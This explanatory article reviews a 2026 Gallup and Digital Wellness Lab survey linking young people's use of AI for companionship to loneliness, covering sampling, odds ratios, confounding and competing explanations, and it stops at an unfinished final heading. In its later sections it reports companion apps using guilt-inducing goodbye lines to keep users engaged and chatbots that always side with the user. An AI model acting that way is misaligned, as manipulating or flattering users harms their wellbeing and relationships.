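# Loneliness among young users of AI companions in the 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab friendship report

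## The survey and its main findings

AI companionship is the use of an AI system for company or friendship rather than for information or advice. Some people use dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a character they can talk to repeatedly. Others open a general assistant like ChatGPT when they want to talk. Parents, doctors and lawmakers disagree about whether such conversations relieve or deepen loneliness in young people.

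On 17 November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a group at Boston Children's Hospital that studies how young people use technology, published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The questions covered their friends, online habits, use of AI and state of mind. A third of respondents had used AI for companionship, and they were lonelier than those who had not. According to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), the researchers warned that their findings cannot show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link.

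### Who ran the survey and who paid for it

The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the study, according to the local news site FingerLakes1 (2026) in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*. The title of Gallup's web page for the report, *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, confirms the connection. Pinterest is a platform for finding and saving images. Its fund gives money to organisations that work on young people's emotional wellbeing, and Pinterest's *Powered by partnership* (2026) describes the aim as helping young people feel "supported, connected and hopeful in a digital age".

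Pinterest had already worked with the Lab on the Inspired Internet Pledge, a commitment by technology companies to make the internet healthier for young people, and became its first signatory in 2023. Gallup had also worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a seven-country study of social connection and then a larger one through the Gallup World Poll.

A platform that advertises itself as harmless has a commercial interest in research of this kind, because it benefits from evidence that some online activities do less harm than others. Pinterest advertises itself this way. Its September 2026 press release, *The wellbeing edit*, opens with the belief that "the best thing you can find online is a reason to go offline", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen wellbeing*, describes that message as central to the company's promotion this year. This interest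 is not evidence that the sponsor shaped the results.

### Who answered

Gallup conducted the survey between 28 May and 21 August 2026 in 16 countries, including the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Japan, Australia and Brazil. It used nonprobability online samples in 14 of them, as FingerLakes1 reported. In the other two, it used probability samples and face-to-face interviews. Gault's description of "online surveys of more than 16,000 young people" is therefore slightly inaccurate on both counts.

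The difference between the two methods affects how far a percentage can be trusted. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how much the result is likely to differ from the true figure. A nonprobability online sample usually consists of people who have signed up with a panel company to fill in questionnaires. Nobody knows how likely a given 17-year-old is to join such a panel, and pollsters can correct only for differences they can measure, such as age and sex. Young people who answer questionnaires online probably spend more time online than their peers and may well have tried more AI products, so the survey's figure for AI companionship could be somewhat too high. The sample size, about 1,000 people per country on average, does not remove this kind of error.

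Gallup surveyed only part of the "generation" that Antipov (2026) described in the headline of *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, an article for the Russian technology site SecurityLab, as having chosen a language model to talk to. Generation Z is most commonly defined as everyone born from 1997 to 2012, who are between 13 and 29 in 2026. Gallup's respondents were born between mid-2003 and mid-2011, which covers about half of those birth years. Most of the missing half are people in their middle and late twenties, many of whom have left education, hold jobs or live with a partner. Their friendships and reasons for talking to a chatbot could be quite different.

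### Loneliness and three kinds of friend

Loneliness is the distressing sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, which is different from being alone. A student in a crowded dormitory can be very lonely, while someone who lives by herself and sees two good friends a month may not be lonely at all. How many friends someone has is therefore a poor guide to how lonely that person feels.

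The researchers divided close friendships by where they began and where they now take place. An in-person friend is one the young person sees mainly face to face. An offline-to-online friend is one the young person first met in person but now contacts mostly online, such as a classmate whose family moved to another city. An online-only friend is one the young person has never met in person, perhaps someone from a game or a fan forum. Many respondents had more than one kind of friend, so the percentages overlap.

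Across the 16 countries, a median of 93% of respondents had a close in-person friend, and a median of 37% had a close online-only friend. Each median is the midpoint between the eighth and ninth countries when all 16 are ranked by percentage. Every country counts equally regardless of population, so the median can differ from the share of all 15,925 respondents.

Respondents also rated in-person friendships more highly than online-only ones. The Russian newspaper Век (Vek), in *Исследование* (2026), reported that 41% rated their in-person friendship as high in support and closeness, compared with 26% of those who rated an online-only friendship. Only 4% had close digital friendships and no in-person friend. Most young people with close online friends therefore had in-person friends too, and 68% wanted more time with friends in real life.

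### What they use AI for

Gallup asked separately about three uses of AI: looking up information (82%), asking for advice (68%) and companionship (33%). The figures add up to more than 100% because many people reported more than one use. Gault gives them as shares of respondents, though Gallup may have calculated them as medians across countries, like the friendship figures.

Most of the young people who have used AI for companionship cannot be friendless. In the survey, 33% of young people had used AI this way, and 93% had a close in-person friend. Even if all of the remaining 7% had used AI for companionship, they would make up only 7 of every 33 users. The other 26, nearly four-fifths, would each have a close in-person friend. This estimate is rough, because medians from different countries do not combine exactly. If young people who use AI for companionship are lonelier than their peers,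 a lack of friends is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason.

Young people with online-only friends were more likely than others to use AI for companionship. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether AI was adding to these young people's human relationships or replacing some of them. In most countries, users were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one, although the ratings varied widely between countries. The researchers advised caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friends, because young people may expect different things of a chatbot and of a friend. For example, someone may rate a chatbot highly because it always answers, but want much more than that from a best friend.

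### What else went with loneliness

AI companionship was one of several factors the survey linked to loneliness. Young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, but the quality of an online-only friendship made no comparable difference. Those who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends were lonelier than those who often talked online with family or with friends they also saw in person.

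The researchers also measured digital attachment, or how strongly a young person is attached to digital devices and media. The measure combines the time someone spends on their most-used platform, how much they are online in bed at night, and how often they feel lost without a phone. According to Vek, 42% of those with very high digital attachment reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. For symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression, the figures were 51% and 23%. The symptom figures came from a screening questionnaire, not from clinical diagnoses.

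Scrolling is also a common response to loneliness. Six in ten respondents said that they often or always scroll when they feel lonely, and 72% often watched short videos. Those who scrolled to cope found it about as helpful as others found time with a friend in person. Yet short-video scrolling was the only online activity in the survey associated with lower ratings of one's own life when the researchers compared young people who were alike on the other factors measured. An activity can evidently feel helpful in the moment without being associated with a better life overall, and the same may be true of talking to an AI.

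Home life mattered more than any of this. FingerLakes1 reported that, again after adjustment, young people who had comfortable family finances, always felt safe at home and had a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite circumstances. Young people without a trusted adult outside the family were also more likely to have no close friend of any of the three kinds. Differences like these, which have nothing to do with AI, must be taken into account when explaining why AI users are lonelier.

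### Having used an AI companion and having one

Some of the coverage turned the 33% into a stronger claim. Gault, writing for the technology news site 404 Media, opened with "33% said they had an AI companion" and only further down wrote that 33% had used AI as a companion. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), a post on a widely read technology forum, reproduced the opening. Antipov kept closer to the survey and wrote of young people who had used AI for friendly conversation, but then gave a third description, calling the lonelier group those who "perceive" AI as a companion.

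Having an AI companion suggests an ongoing relationship, probably with one particular character or app. A person can use AI for companionship without one. A girl who talked to ChatGPT for an hour after a bad day at school and never did so again has used AI for companionship, but she wouldn't naturally say that she has an AI companion. A boy who has talked to the same Replika character every night for two years would. Everyone who has an AI companion has also used AI for companionship, so the 33% is an upper limit on the share of respondents with an AI companion, and the true share could be far lower. Heavy use of AI of any kind is less common than headlines suggest. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, nearly half of young people had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, if at all.

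Another survey makes this mistake easy to make. In September 2026 Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, released research from 11 countries in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults said they have an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reported that most of those who have one open up to it more readily than to certain friends or family members, by their own account. Young Life measured how many young people have an AI companion, while Gallup measured how many had ever used AI for company, so the similar figures do not confirm each other. If a third of young people had an AI companion, the share who had ever used AI for company ought to be larger than a third, and Gallup's figure is not. The most likely explanation is that the surveys reached different groups of young people, or that respondents understood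 the word "companion" differently.

Because of the looser wording, the loneliness result compares everyone who has used AI for companionship, even occasionally, with everyone who has not. If loneliness is concentrated among the heaviest users, the many light users will lower the group's average and make the link look weaker than it is for the people of most concern. If the link is similar at every level of use, grouping all users together will change the result little. A single yes-or-no answer is not enough to tell which is the case.

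Vek reported that results from a further phase of the project, a closer study of young people's own experiences, should appear in early 2027. That phase would be a natural place to ask how often young people turn to AI for company and what they were feeling when they first did.

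## How loneliness was measured and how large the link is

Young people who had used AI for companionship were lonelier than those who had not, but the size of the difference could not be found. Gault and Antipov both report the difference without giving a number, and their descriptions would fit a gap of anywhere from two to twenty percentage points. The loneliness rate in each group, the odds ratio and its uncertainty are missing, and it is unclear which characteristics, if any, the researchers adjusted for.

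The survey's figures for digital attachment are more complete than its figures for AI. They can't replace the missing AI figures, but they show how an odds ratio works and how strong a link with loneliness can be in this survey.

### What the survey asked

The exact loneliness question could not be found either, nor could the cut-off for counting someone as lonely. Journalists described the results in different terms. Vek wrote of "marked" loneliness, which implies a range of answers with a cut-off. Gault wrote that young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, which suggests a question about frequency. Antipov wrote that AI users more often reported feeling socially isolated, which is not quite the same as loneliness.

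The choice of cut-off can greatly change how large a link appears. Suppose a survey asks two groups of 100 people how often they feel lonely. In group A, 15 answer never, 25 rarely, 35 sometimes, 17 often and 8 always. In group B, the numbers are 25, 30, 30, 11 and 4. The table applies three cut-offs to these invented answers.

| Answers that count as lonely | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio of A to B |
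|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 8% | 4% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| Often or always | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 1.7 |
| Sometimes, often or always | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 1.3 |

People in group A are twice as likely to be lonely with the strictest cut-off but only a third more likely with the loosest, and both figures are correct. Yet the gap in percentage points is almost four times as large with the loosest cut-off.

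The period a question covers also affects the answers, because asking about yesterday picks up more passing moods than asking about the past year. Gallup needed a question that worked in many languages, too. French *seul* and Spanish *solo* can mean alone or lonely, so a careless translation would count some people who are content to be alone as lonely.

The wording of the AI companionship question could not be found. Antipov describes it as a question about friendly conversation, while Gault describes it as one about using AI "as a companion". A boy who trades jokes with ChatGPT while doing his homework might say yes to the first and no to the second. Neither journalist mentions a time limit, so the 33% probably includes anyone who had ever used AI this way, though the coverage may have left a limit out. The phrase "in the past month" in Gault's article refers to a result about how often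 young people use AI for any purpose.

Another survey from the same laboratory cannot fill this gap. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reported on teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States, which are all among Gallup's 16 countries. But it was a separate project with its own questionnaire, and a small change in wording could lead many light users to answer a yes-or-no question differently.

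### How a standard loneliness scale works

Psychologists most often measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The 1996 version has 20 questions about how often a person has certain feelings. Some are about negative feelings, such as being left out, and others are about positive ones, such as having people to turn to. People answer each question on a scale from "never" (one point) to "always" (four points). Researchers reverse the points for the positive questions and add up the results. Totals range from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness.

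Large surveys rarely have room for 20 questions, so many use a three-question version. The questions cover how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each has three possible answers, and totals run from 3 to 9. Researchers often count people who score 6 or more as lonely, but that cutoff is a convention. Neither version has a medical threshold like those for high blood pressure.

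None of the 20 questions contains the word "lonely", which helps with respondents who would be embarrassed to call themselves lonely or have never thought of themselves that way. Asking several questions also reduces the effect of misreading one. Misunderstanding one of the 20 changes a respondent's score by at most three points, while misunderstanding a single direct question may put the respondent in the wrong group.

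A poll in Hong Kong suggests that the two approaches can give opposite results. Chan (2026) reported in *Gen Z underestimates impact of social media on loneliness* that active social media users scored higher on the loneliness scale but saw themselves as less isolated. If something similar is true of young people who talk to chatbots, a survey that asked them directly whether they felt lonely would understate the link with AI companionship. The poll was about social media, so this is only a possibility, but it is a good reason to want Gallup's exact question before treating its result as equivalent to one from the UCLA scale.

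The standard scale is ambiguous for people who use AI companions. A girl who talks to a Replika character every night might answer that she never lacks companionship because she counts the character, while another girl with the same habits might leave it out and answer "often". The longer version also asks about "people" to talk to, which seems to exclude chatbots, but it dates from long before anyone had to make that distinction. Researchers who study AI companionship should tell respondents whether to count AI.

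*Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025), the Digital Wellness Lab's survey of American teenagers, credits some of its questions to a published scale of young people's quality of life. If the researchers likewise used only some questions from a loneliness scale in Gallup's survey, the individual questions would be sound, but their total could not be compared with totals from the full scale.

### From percentages to an odds ratio

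In Gallup's survey, 42% of young people with very high digital attachment reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. The gap is 22 percentage points, and the first rate is 2.1 times the second.

An odds ratio uses the same two percentages in a different way. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Of every 100 very attached young people, 42 were lonely and 58 were not, so the odds of loneliness were 42 divided by 58, or about 0.72. Among every 100 with low attachment, 20 were lonely and 80 were not, which gives odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

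(0.42 ÷ 0.58) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 0.724 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 2.9

The loneliness rate was 42% among the very attached and 20% in the comparison group, or about 2.1 times as high. The 2.9 figure is the ratio of the odds of being lonely. Reading it as "2.9 times more likely to be lonely" would imply a rate of 58% among the very attached, 16 points above the actual rate.

The error comes from the denominator of each fraction. As loneliness becomes more common, the number of lonely people rises and the number who are not lonely falls, so the odds grow faster than the rate. When an outcome is rare, that fall hardly matters, because almost everyone is still in the group without it. The last row of the table shows this with a hypothetical outcome a tenth as common as loneliness. The row for anxiety and depression uses the survey's own figures for moderate or severe symptoms.

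| Outcome | Very high attachment | Low attachment | Gap | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked loneliness | 42% | 20% | 22 points | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Anxiety or depression symptoms | 51% | 23% | 28 points | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Invented rare outcome | 4.2% | 2.0% | 2.2 points | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Measured by ratios of rates, digital attachment's link with loneliness is almost the same size as its link with anxiety and depression. The odds ratios are further apart, at 2.9 for loneliness and 3.5 for anxiety and depression, but much of that gap arises because symptoms of anxiety and depression were more common to begin with. An odds ratio also can't be used to multiply a rate. Multiplying the 23% by 3.5 gives about 80%, but 51% of very attached young people had symptoms.

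Researchers still have good reasons to use odds ratios. In the invented example with three cut-offs, widening the definition of loneliness lowered the ratio of rates from 2.0 to 1.3, but the odds ratio only from 2.1 to 1.8. The size of an odds ratio also stays the same whether researchers count the people who are lonely or those who are not. The very attached had 2.9 times the odds of being lonely, and the others had 2.9 times the odds of not being lonely. The ratio of rates does change, since the very attached were 2.1 times as likely to be lonely, but the others were only 1.4 times as likely not to be.

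An odds ratio is safest to read alongside the two percentages behind it. If a report gives only the odds ratio and the comparison group's rate, a reader can calculate the other group's rate. For example, if 20% of the comparison group is lonely, its odds of loneliness are 0.25 (20 divided by 80). With an odds ratio of 1.5, the other group's odds are 0.375, which is a rate of about 27% (0.375 divided by 1.375). A report might describe this group as "50% more likely" to be lonely, but the difference is about 27 lonely people in every 100 instead of 20.

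### How uncertain an odds ratio can be

An odds ratio of 2.9 is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on how many people were in each group. Those numbers could not be found for digital attachment, but the way the uncertainty is calculated still shows why an odds ratio for AI companionship would mean little without a confidence interval.

To calculate a 95% confidence interval for an odds ratio, statisticians first take its natural logarithm. The standard error of that logarithm, which measures how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the numbers of lonely and not-lonely people in the two groups. Statisticians add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm, then undo the logarithm to get the two ends of the interval. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each,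 about 95% of the intervals would contain the true odds ratio.

If each group had 1,000 members, the four numbers would be 420, 580, 200 and 800, and the interval would run from about 2.4 to 3.5. With only 200 members in each group, the odds ratio would still be 2.9, but the interval would run from about 1.9 to 4.5, so the link might be modest or very strong. The smallest of the four numbers affects the width of the interval most, so a survey with thousands of respondents can still give an imprecise odds ratio if few of them are in one of the groups.

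### The AI link beside the survey's other links

The available figures don't show whether the link between AI companionship and loneliness is large or small. Gault writes that a person's material conditions shape how they form friendships more than access to a chatbot does, citing the finding that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no close friends. That finding may well be important, but it concerns having friends rather than feeling lonely, and Gault gives no comparable figure for AI. The survey also found a 3.4-point difference between young people with favourable and unfavourable home lives, but this was in how they rated their lives, not in how lonely they felt.

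Digital attachment is the natural comparison because the outcome is also loneliness, but it would be unfair to expect AI companionship to match its 22-point gap. That gap is between young people with very high attachment and those with low attachment, leaving out everyone in between, whereas the AI comparison divides all respondents by a single yes-or-no answer.

The size of the gap depends on which groups are compared. Take an example with four equally large groups, ordered from lowest to highest digital attachment, in which 20%, 27%, 35% and 42% are lonely. The first and last figures are real, and the middle two are invented. Comparing the top group with the bottom one gives a gap of 22 points and an odds ratio of 2.9. Comparing the upper half with the lower half gives 38.5% against 23.5%, a gap of 15 points and an odds ratio of 2.0. The link is equally strong in both cases, but the second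 gap is about a third smaller in percentage points because that comparison includes everyone.

If Gallup's tables showed a gap of about 15 points in loneliness rates between people who had used AI for companionship and those who had not, AI companionship would be roughly level with digital attachment as a correlate of loneliness. A gap of three or four points would make it a minor correlate. Without the rates for both groups, it is impossible to tell which is closer to the truth.

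The way the researchers measured digital attachment may also have strengthened its link with loneliness. One component is how often someone feels lost without a phone, which is a question about distress. People who readily report one unpleasant feeling tend to report others, so some overlap with loneliness is likely even if phones have nothing to do with it. Another component is being online in bed at night, and people who sleep badly because they are unhappy have more time to do that. Whether someone has used AI for company is a more factual question, so this problem should affect it less, although respondents still have to decide what counts as company.

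### Which characteristics the researchers adjusted for

It is unclear whether the researchers adjusted the AI result for other differences between users and non-users. The coverage does give a full list of such adjustments, called controls, for a different result. The link between having no close friend of any kind and lacking a trusted adult remained substantial after the researchers accounted for country of residence, gender, age, how urban the area was and the quality of the relationship with parents or caregivers. Vek gives a similar but less complete list (age, sex, country and "other factors") for the link between short videos and lower life ratings. The researchers may have used the same controls for AI companionship, but the coverage does not confirm this.

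An adjusted odds ratio usually comes from a method called logistic regression. In its simplest form, the researcher fits an equation like this one:

log(odds of loneliness) = a + b × AI + c × age + d × gender + …

Here AI equals 1 for someone who has used AI for companionship and 0 for everyone else. b is the difference in the logarithm of the odds between a user and a non-user of the same age, gender and so on. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power b gives the adjusted odds ratio, so a b of 0.4 would give an odds ratio of about 1.5. If b fell from 0.4 to 0.1 when the researcher added age, age differences between users and non-users would explain most of the original link.

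The adjusted result depends on which characteristics are in the equation and how well the survey measured them. For example, many 15-year-olds do not know what their parents earn, so the Lab's belonging questionnaire asked how many bathrooms the home had, whether the family owned a dishwasher and how often it had travelled abroad on holiday in the past year. These questions separate rich from poor households better than a teenager's guess at an income. If family wealth were measured poorly, the result for AI would still include some of its influence. Adjustment cannot account for characteristics that the survey did not measure.

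### Combining 16 countries

Country is probably the most important control in a survey of this kind, because both AI use and loneliness differ between countries. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, 20% of young people said they used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. These figures cover every use of AI, but use for companionship may vary as much. Countries also differ in how willing people are to admit to loneliness and in the words they have for it.

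Differences between countries can create a link between AI companionship and loneliness in combined data, even if no single country has one. Suppose two imaginary countries have 1,000 respondents each. In the first, 20% use AI for companionship, and 20% of both users and non-users are lonely. In the second, 50% use AI for companionship, and 40% of both groups are lonely. Neither country has a link, but when their data are combined, 240 of the 700 users (34%) are lonely, compared with 360 of the 1,300 non-users (28%). This gap of more than six points appears only because AI companionship and loneliness are both more common in the second country.

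Gallup could have avoided this by including country in a regression, or by calculating the gap in each country and reporting the median of the 16 gaps. The survey's friendship percentages are medians across countries, but no description was found of how the researchers combined countries for the loneliness comparison. The median gap describes a typical country, while a regression on all respondents produces one figure that gives more weight to countries with larger samples or more even numbers of users and non-users.

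A breakdown by country would be the most useful table Gallup could add. If users were lonelier in all 16 countries, a translation problem or one unusual panel would be unlikely to explain the result. If the link came from four or five countries, researchers would want to know what those countries had in common.

### What recruitment means for precision

With 15,925 respondents, random error should be small. If a third of them had used AI for companionship, the comparison would be between about 5,300 users and twice as many non-users. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error for the gap in loneliness would be less than two percentage points. A two-point gap would therefore be enough to rule out chance as the likely explanation, which is another reason not to assume that "lonelier" means a large difference.

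Estimates for a single country are much less precise. With a sample of about 1,000, the margin of error is roughly three points for a single percentage and nearly seven for a comparison between 330 users and 670 non-users. Some differences between countries are still far too large for chance to explain. Among people who used AI for companionship, almost half of Australians gave it a high rating for quality, compared with only 12% of Poles. But if the loneliness gap between users and non-users were four points in Australia and eight in Poland, researchers could conclude very little about whether the two countries really differed.

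These calculations assume random selection, but Gallup's samples were not random in the 14 countries where it used nonprobability online samples. No information could be found on how Gallup's suppliers recruited respondents there or how Gallup weighted the answers. If the samples came from opt-in panels, which people choose to join, a margin of error measures only the chance variation from sampling among people willing to join.

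If 20% of young people were lonely and lonely people were twice as likely to join a survey panel, the panel would have 40 other members for every 20 lonely ones, instead of 80. A survey of the panel would then find that 33% are lonely. The margin of error would be three points with 1,000 respondents and less than one point with 16,000. Both ranges would miss the true figure of 20%, but the larger survey would look more trustworthy.

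Pollsters can correct some of this by giving more weight to answers from groups that are too small in the sample, or by selecting respondents so that the sample resembles the population. For a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) on American adults' emotional and social uses of AI, YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users and narrowed them down to 4,031, matching them on gender, age, race and education to a sample built from US census data. Those four characteristics don't measure how much time someone spends online each day or how readily they would confide in a chatbot.

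The odds ratio is less vulnerable to this problem than the percentages. If 30% of AI users and 20% of non-users were lonely, and lonely people in both groups were twice as likely to join the panel, the survey would find 46% and 33%. Both rates would be much too high, and the gap would grow from 10 points to 13. But the odds of being lonely would double in both groups, so the odds ratio would still be 1.7. Over-recruiting lonely people or AI users does not distort it as long as the two tendencies are independent.

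Loneliness may affect who joins a survey panel differently among AI users and non-users. Someone awake at two in the morning with nobody to talk to might open a chatbot and also fill in surveys for a little money. If lonely AI users were three times as likely to join as other AI users, while lonely non-users were still only twice as likely as other non-users, the odds ratio in this example would rise from 1.7 to 2.6. A panel that attracted people who were either lonely or keen on technology could instead make the link look weaker than it is. Standard weights for age and sex would not remove either distortion.

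The two countries where Gallup used probability samples offer a partial check. If the odds ratio there were similar to the one in the other 14, opt-in recruitment would be a less likely explanation for the link. The comparison would be imperfect because interviewers in those two countries asked the questions in person, and people may be less willing to admit to an interviewer that they are lonely or confide in a chatbot. The way a survey reaches people can even reverse a result. In the 2022 to 2024 Global Flourishing survey of 23 countries, wellbeing rose with age among people who answered online and fell with age among those who answered by telephone.

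## Four explanations of the link

Gault reported that Gallup's researchers left open whether loneliness, AI or other circumstances explain the link. AI companionship could make young people more or less lonely, and counting these effects separately gives four explanations to compare.

### Loneliness leads young people to AI

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) describe loneliness as a state that pushes people to look for company. They argue that if nobody is available, people may turn to a substitute such as an AI companion. Rose Guingrich, a researcher who studies companion chatbots, made the same argument on the radio programme Science Friday, describing people turning to chatbots to fill "unmet social needs".

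Loneliness alone does not explain why someone would choose a chatbot over a person. A 16-year-old who feels left out at eleven on a Sunday night could text a classmate, but she may get a one-word reply, or no reply and an awkward Monday morning. ChatGPT will answer within seconds, and nobody at school will know. *Artificial Intimacy*, The Common Reader's review of a book by Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, lists other attractions. Someone talking to a chatbot needs no patience, can control what he reveals, and has no reason to regret blurting something out. These attractions matter most to people who find conversation difficult.

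In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School rates AI companions and four other things people become attached to (objects, celebrities, pets and humans) on seven features. Humans lack two of the features because they are not always available and sometimes judge. Pets have both, but cannot show that they understand a problem or take someone's side. Only AI companions have all seven, although one of these is only the appearance of an inner life. The ratings are De Freitas's judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

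The link could arise because some people turn to AI companions when they are already lonely, even if most users were not lonely when they started. The Imagining the Digital Future Center lists amusement, personal advice and company when lonely among people's uses of AI companions. Suppose 20% of non-users are lonely, and so are 20% of the nine in ten users who started for reasons other than loneliness. If the remaining tenth of users are all lonely people who came for company, 28% of users would be lonely. That is eight percentage points higher than the rate among non-users, even though AI has not changed how anyone feels in this example.

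### AI companionship makes people lonelier

Yutong Zhang, who studied Character.AI users at Stanford University, calls AI companionship a "social snack". It offers a quick fix for loneliness but lacks what people need for long-term wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). A student who is lonely enough to call a friend might talk to a chatbot instead and feel better for the evening. The next evening she is lonely again, and the friendship is a little weaker because she didn't call.

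On this view, the discomfort of loneliness is useful because it pushes people to seek company. The psychologist Paul Bloom defends that discomfort in a New Yorker essay, which the International Society for Presence Research shortened under the title *AI is about to solve loneliness. That's a problem* (2025). If relief comes too easily, people could lose their reason to make an effort with others.

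AI can also take time from friends, but only if the user would otherwise have spent that time with them rather than, say, watching short videos. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader form of displacement, in which AI takes over things people used to do for one another. For example, a boy who asks ChatGPT to explain his maths homework no longer needs to message a classmate for help, so the two also lose a chance to chat about their weekend.

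This broader displacement would help explain Gallup's result only if young people who use AI for companionship also rely on it more for other things, or if companionship displaces more human contact than homework help does. Many young people who had not used AI for companionship do use it for information and advice, so displacement through everyday tasks should make some of them lonelier too.

Other psychologists think the main problem is what the conversations lack. The Star's *Lonely?* quotes the organisational psychologist Adam Grant, who argues that people need to feel both that others value them and that they add value to others' lives. A friend who needs a lift to the airport or advice about a breakup lets someone be useful. A chatbot needs no such help, so Grant writes that "AI chatbots aren't companions–they're servants". The psychologist Clay Routledge makes a similar case in *I’ve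 spent 25 years studying loneliness* (2026). He objects to treating social connection as a resource that people receive when others are kind and attentive. If connection were only that, a well-designed chatbot would be enough. He adds that a friend, unlike a chatbot, chooses to turn up, and that this choice encourages people to do the same for others.

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, also suggests that conversations with chatbots may lack the chance to give back. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, she says that someone talking to a chatbot can get a lot from it but "never have the chance to give something back".

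The argument about mattering is a good reason to doubt that chatbots cure loneliness, but it does not show that they cause it. The Star's article advises lonely readers to try a book instead, though a book does not need its reader either. The article explains that books connect readers to other human minds. That may explain why a book helps more, but not why a chatbot would do harm. A chatbot would have to displace human relationships or change how people feel about them to leave people lonelier than before.

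Turkle describes how the second explanation could work. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she says in Hayes (2026), *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. Loneliness can therefore grow when expectations rise, even if no friendship changes. For example, someone who gets used to a chatbot replying in three seconds may start to feel neglected by a friend who has always taken three hours.

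Chatbots that always agree may also leave young people with less practice at the difficult parts of friendship. The psychologist Anat Perry, in Laine Perfas (2026), *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, gives the example of a friend who tells someone to get out of bed or to apologise. People dislike hearing this, Perry says, but it is how they grow socially and morally. Jonathan Gruber similarly says in Einhorn Collaborative's *Insisting on What AI Still Can’t Replace* that someone whose chatbot insists he was right in an argument with a friend has little reason to make up.

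De Freitas disagrees with Grant's claim that chatbots "have no needs to care for", pointing out that companion apps often act as though they do. Some respond to a user's goodbye with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Companies that earn more when people stay longer have a reason to design apps this way. A user may then feel needed and give the AI care that would otherwise have gone to people. If De Freitas is right, users who feel responsible for their companion should withdraw from people more than users who seek as much comfort from it but don't feel responsible for it.

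### AI companionship relieves loneliness

De Freitas is also the best-known defender of the opposite view. He got the idea for his research on loneliness from interviews with Replika's chief executive and investors, who told him that people used the app because they were lonely and that it helped. They had a commercial interest in that claim, but De Freitas and colleagues later tested it in experiments. He also built his own caring chatbot and talked to it for 15 minutes a day. He told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that these conversations made him feel better and that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief".

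De Freitas and colleagues propose that AI companions reduce loneliness by making users feel heard, which means that users believe someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. When a lonely person describes a bad day, the AI keeps track of what she said, asks about it and responds warmly. She feels understood, and since a perceived lack of support is one of the main sources of loneliness, she feels less lonely. Talking to an attentive listener is also part of how psychotherapy helps. The software has no feelings, but on this account the relief depends on how the user perceives the conversation.

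This explanation can hold even if AI is a worse companion than a friend. For someone with nobody to talk to at midnight, the alternative to a chatbot may be another hour of scrolling. Bloom defends loneliness, but he wonders whether colleagues who dismiss artificial empathy lack empathy for the people it could help most. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on Li's study, suggests that AI companions could be valuable to isolated people, such as elderly adults, who lack the many opportunities university students have to meet others.

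The benefits might also extend beyond the conversation. De Freitas draws on attachment theory, a psychological account of the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, a reliable caregiver is both a safe haven, where a frightened child finds comfort, and a secure base, which gives the child confidence to explore. If an AI companion works as a secure base, a shy teenager who practises a difficult conversation with it might then have that conversation with a classmate. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Chicago Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News*, also accepts that chatbots help some people converse better with their human friends, although she does not think chatbots can be ideal friends. De Freitas admits that the secure base is the part of his theory with the most tentative evidence.

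Gallup found that people who used AI for companionship were lonelier than everyone else. If relief were the only cause of the link, they would be less lonely. This explanation therefore also has to assume that lonelier people are the ones who start using AI for companionship, and that it does not relieve enough of their loneliness to bring them level with non-users.

The assumption is plausible. People who take painkillers are in more pain, on average, than people who don't, even though painkillers work. Suppose future users average 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale and everyone else averages 40, and AI companionship then lowers the users' average by four points. A survey would then find users lonelier than non-users, at 46 compared with 40, even though AI companionship had made them less lonely.

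De Freitas and colleagues make the same point about earlier surveys of Replika users, calling it an "overwhelming problem" that such surveys cannot separate an app's effect from differences between the people who choose it and those who don't. But the assumption also limits how far the survey can support their view. A six-point gap fits equally well with users who started six points lonelier and were unaffected by AI, or who started two points lonelier and became four points lonelier still.

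### Shared circumstances produce both

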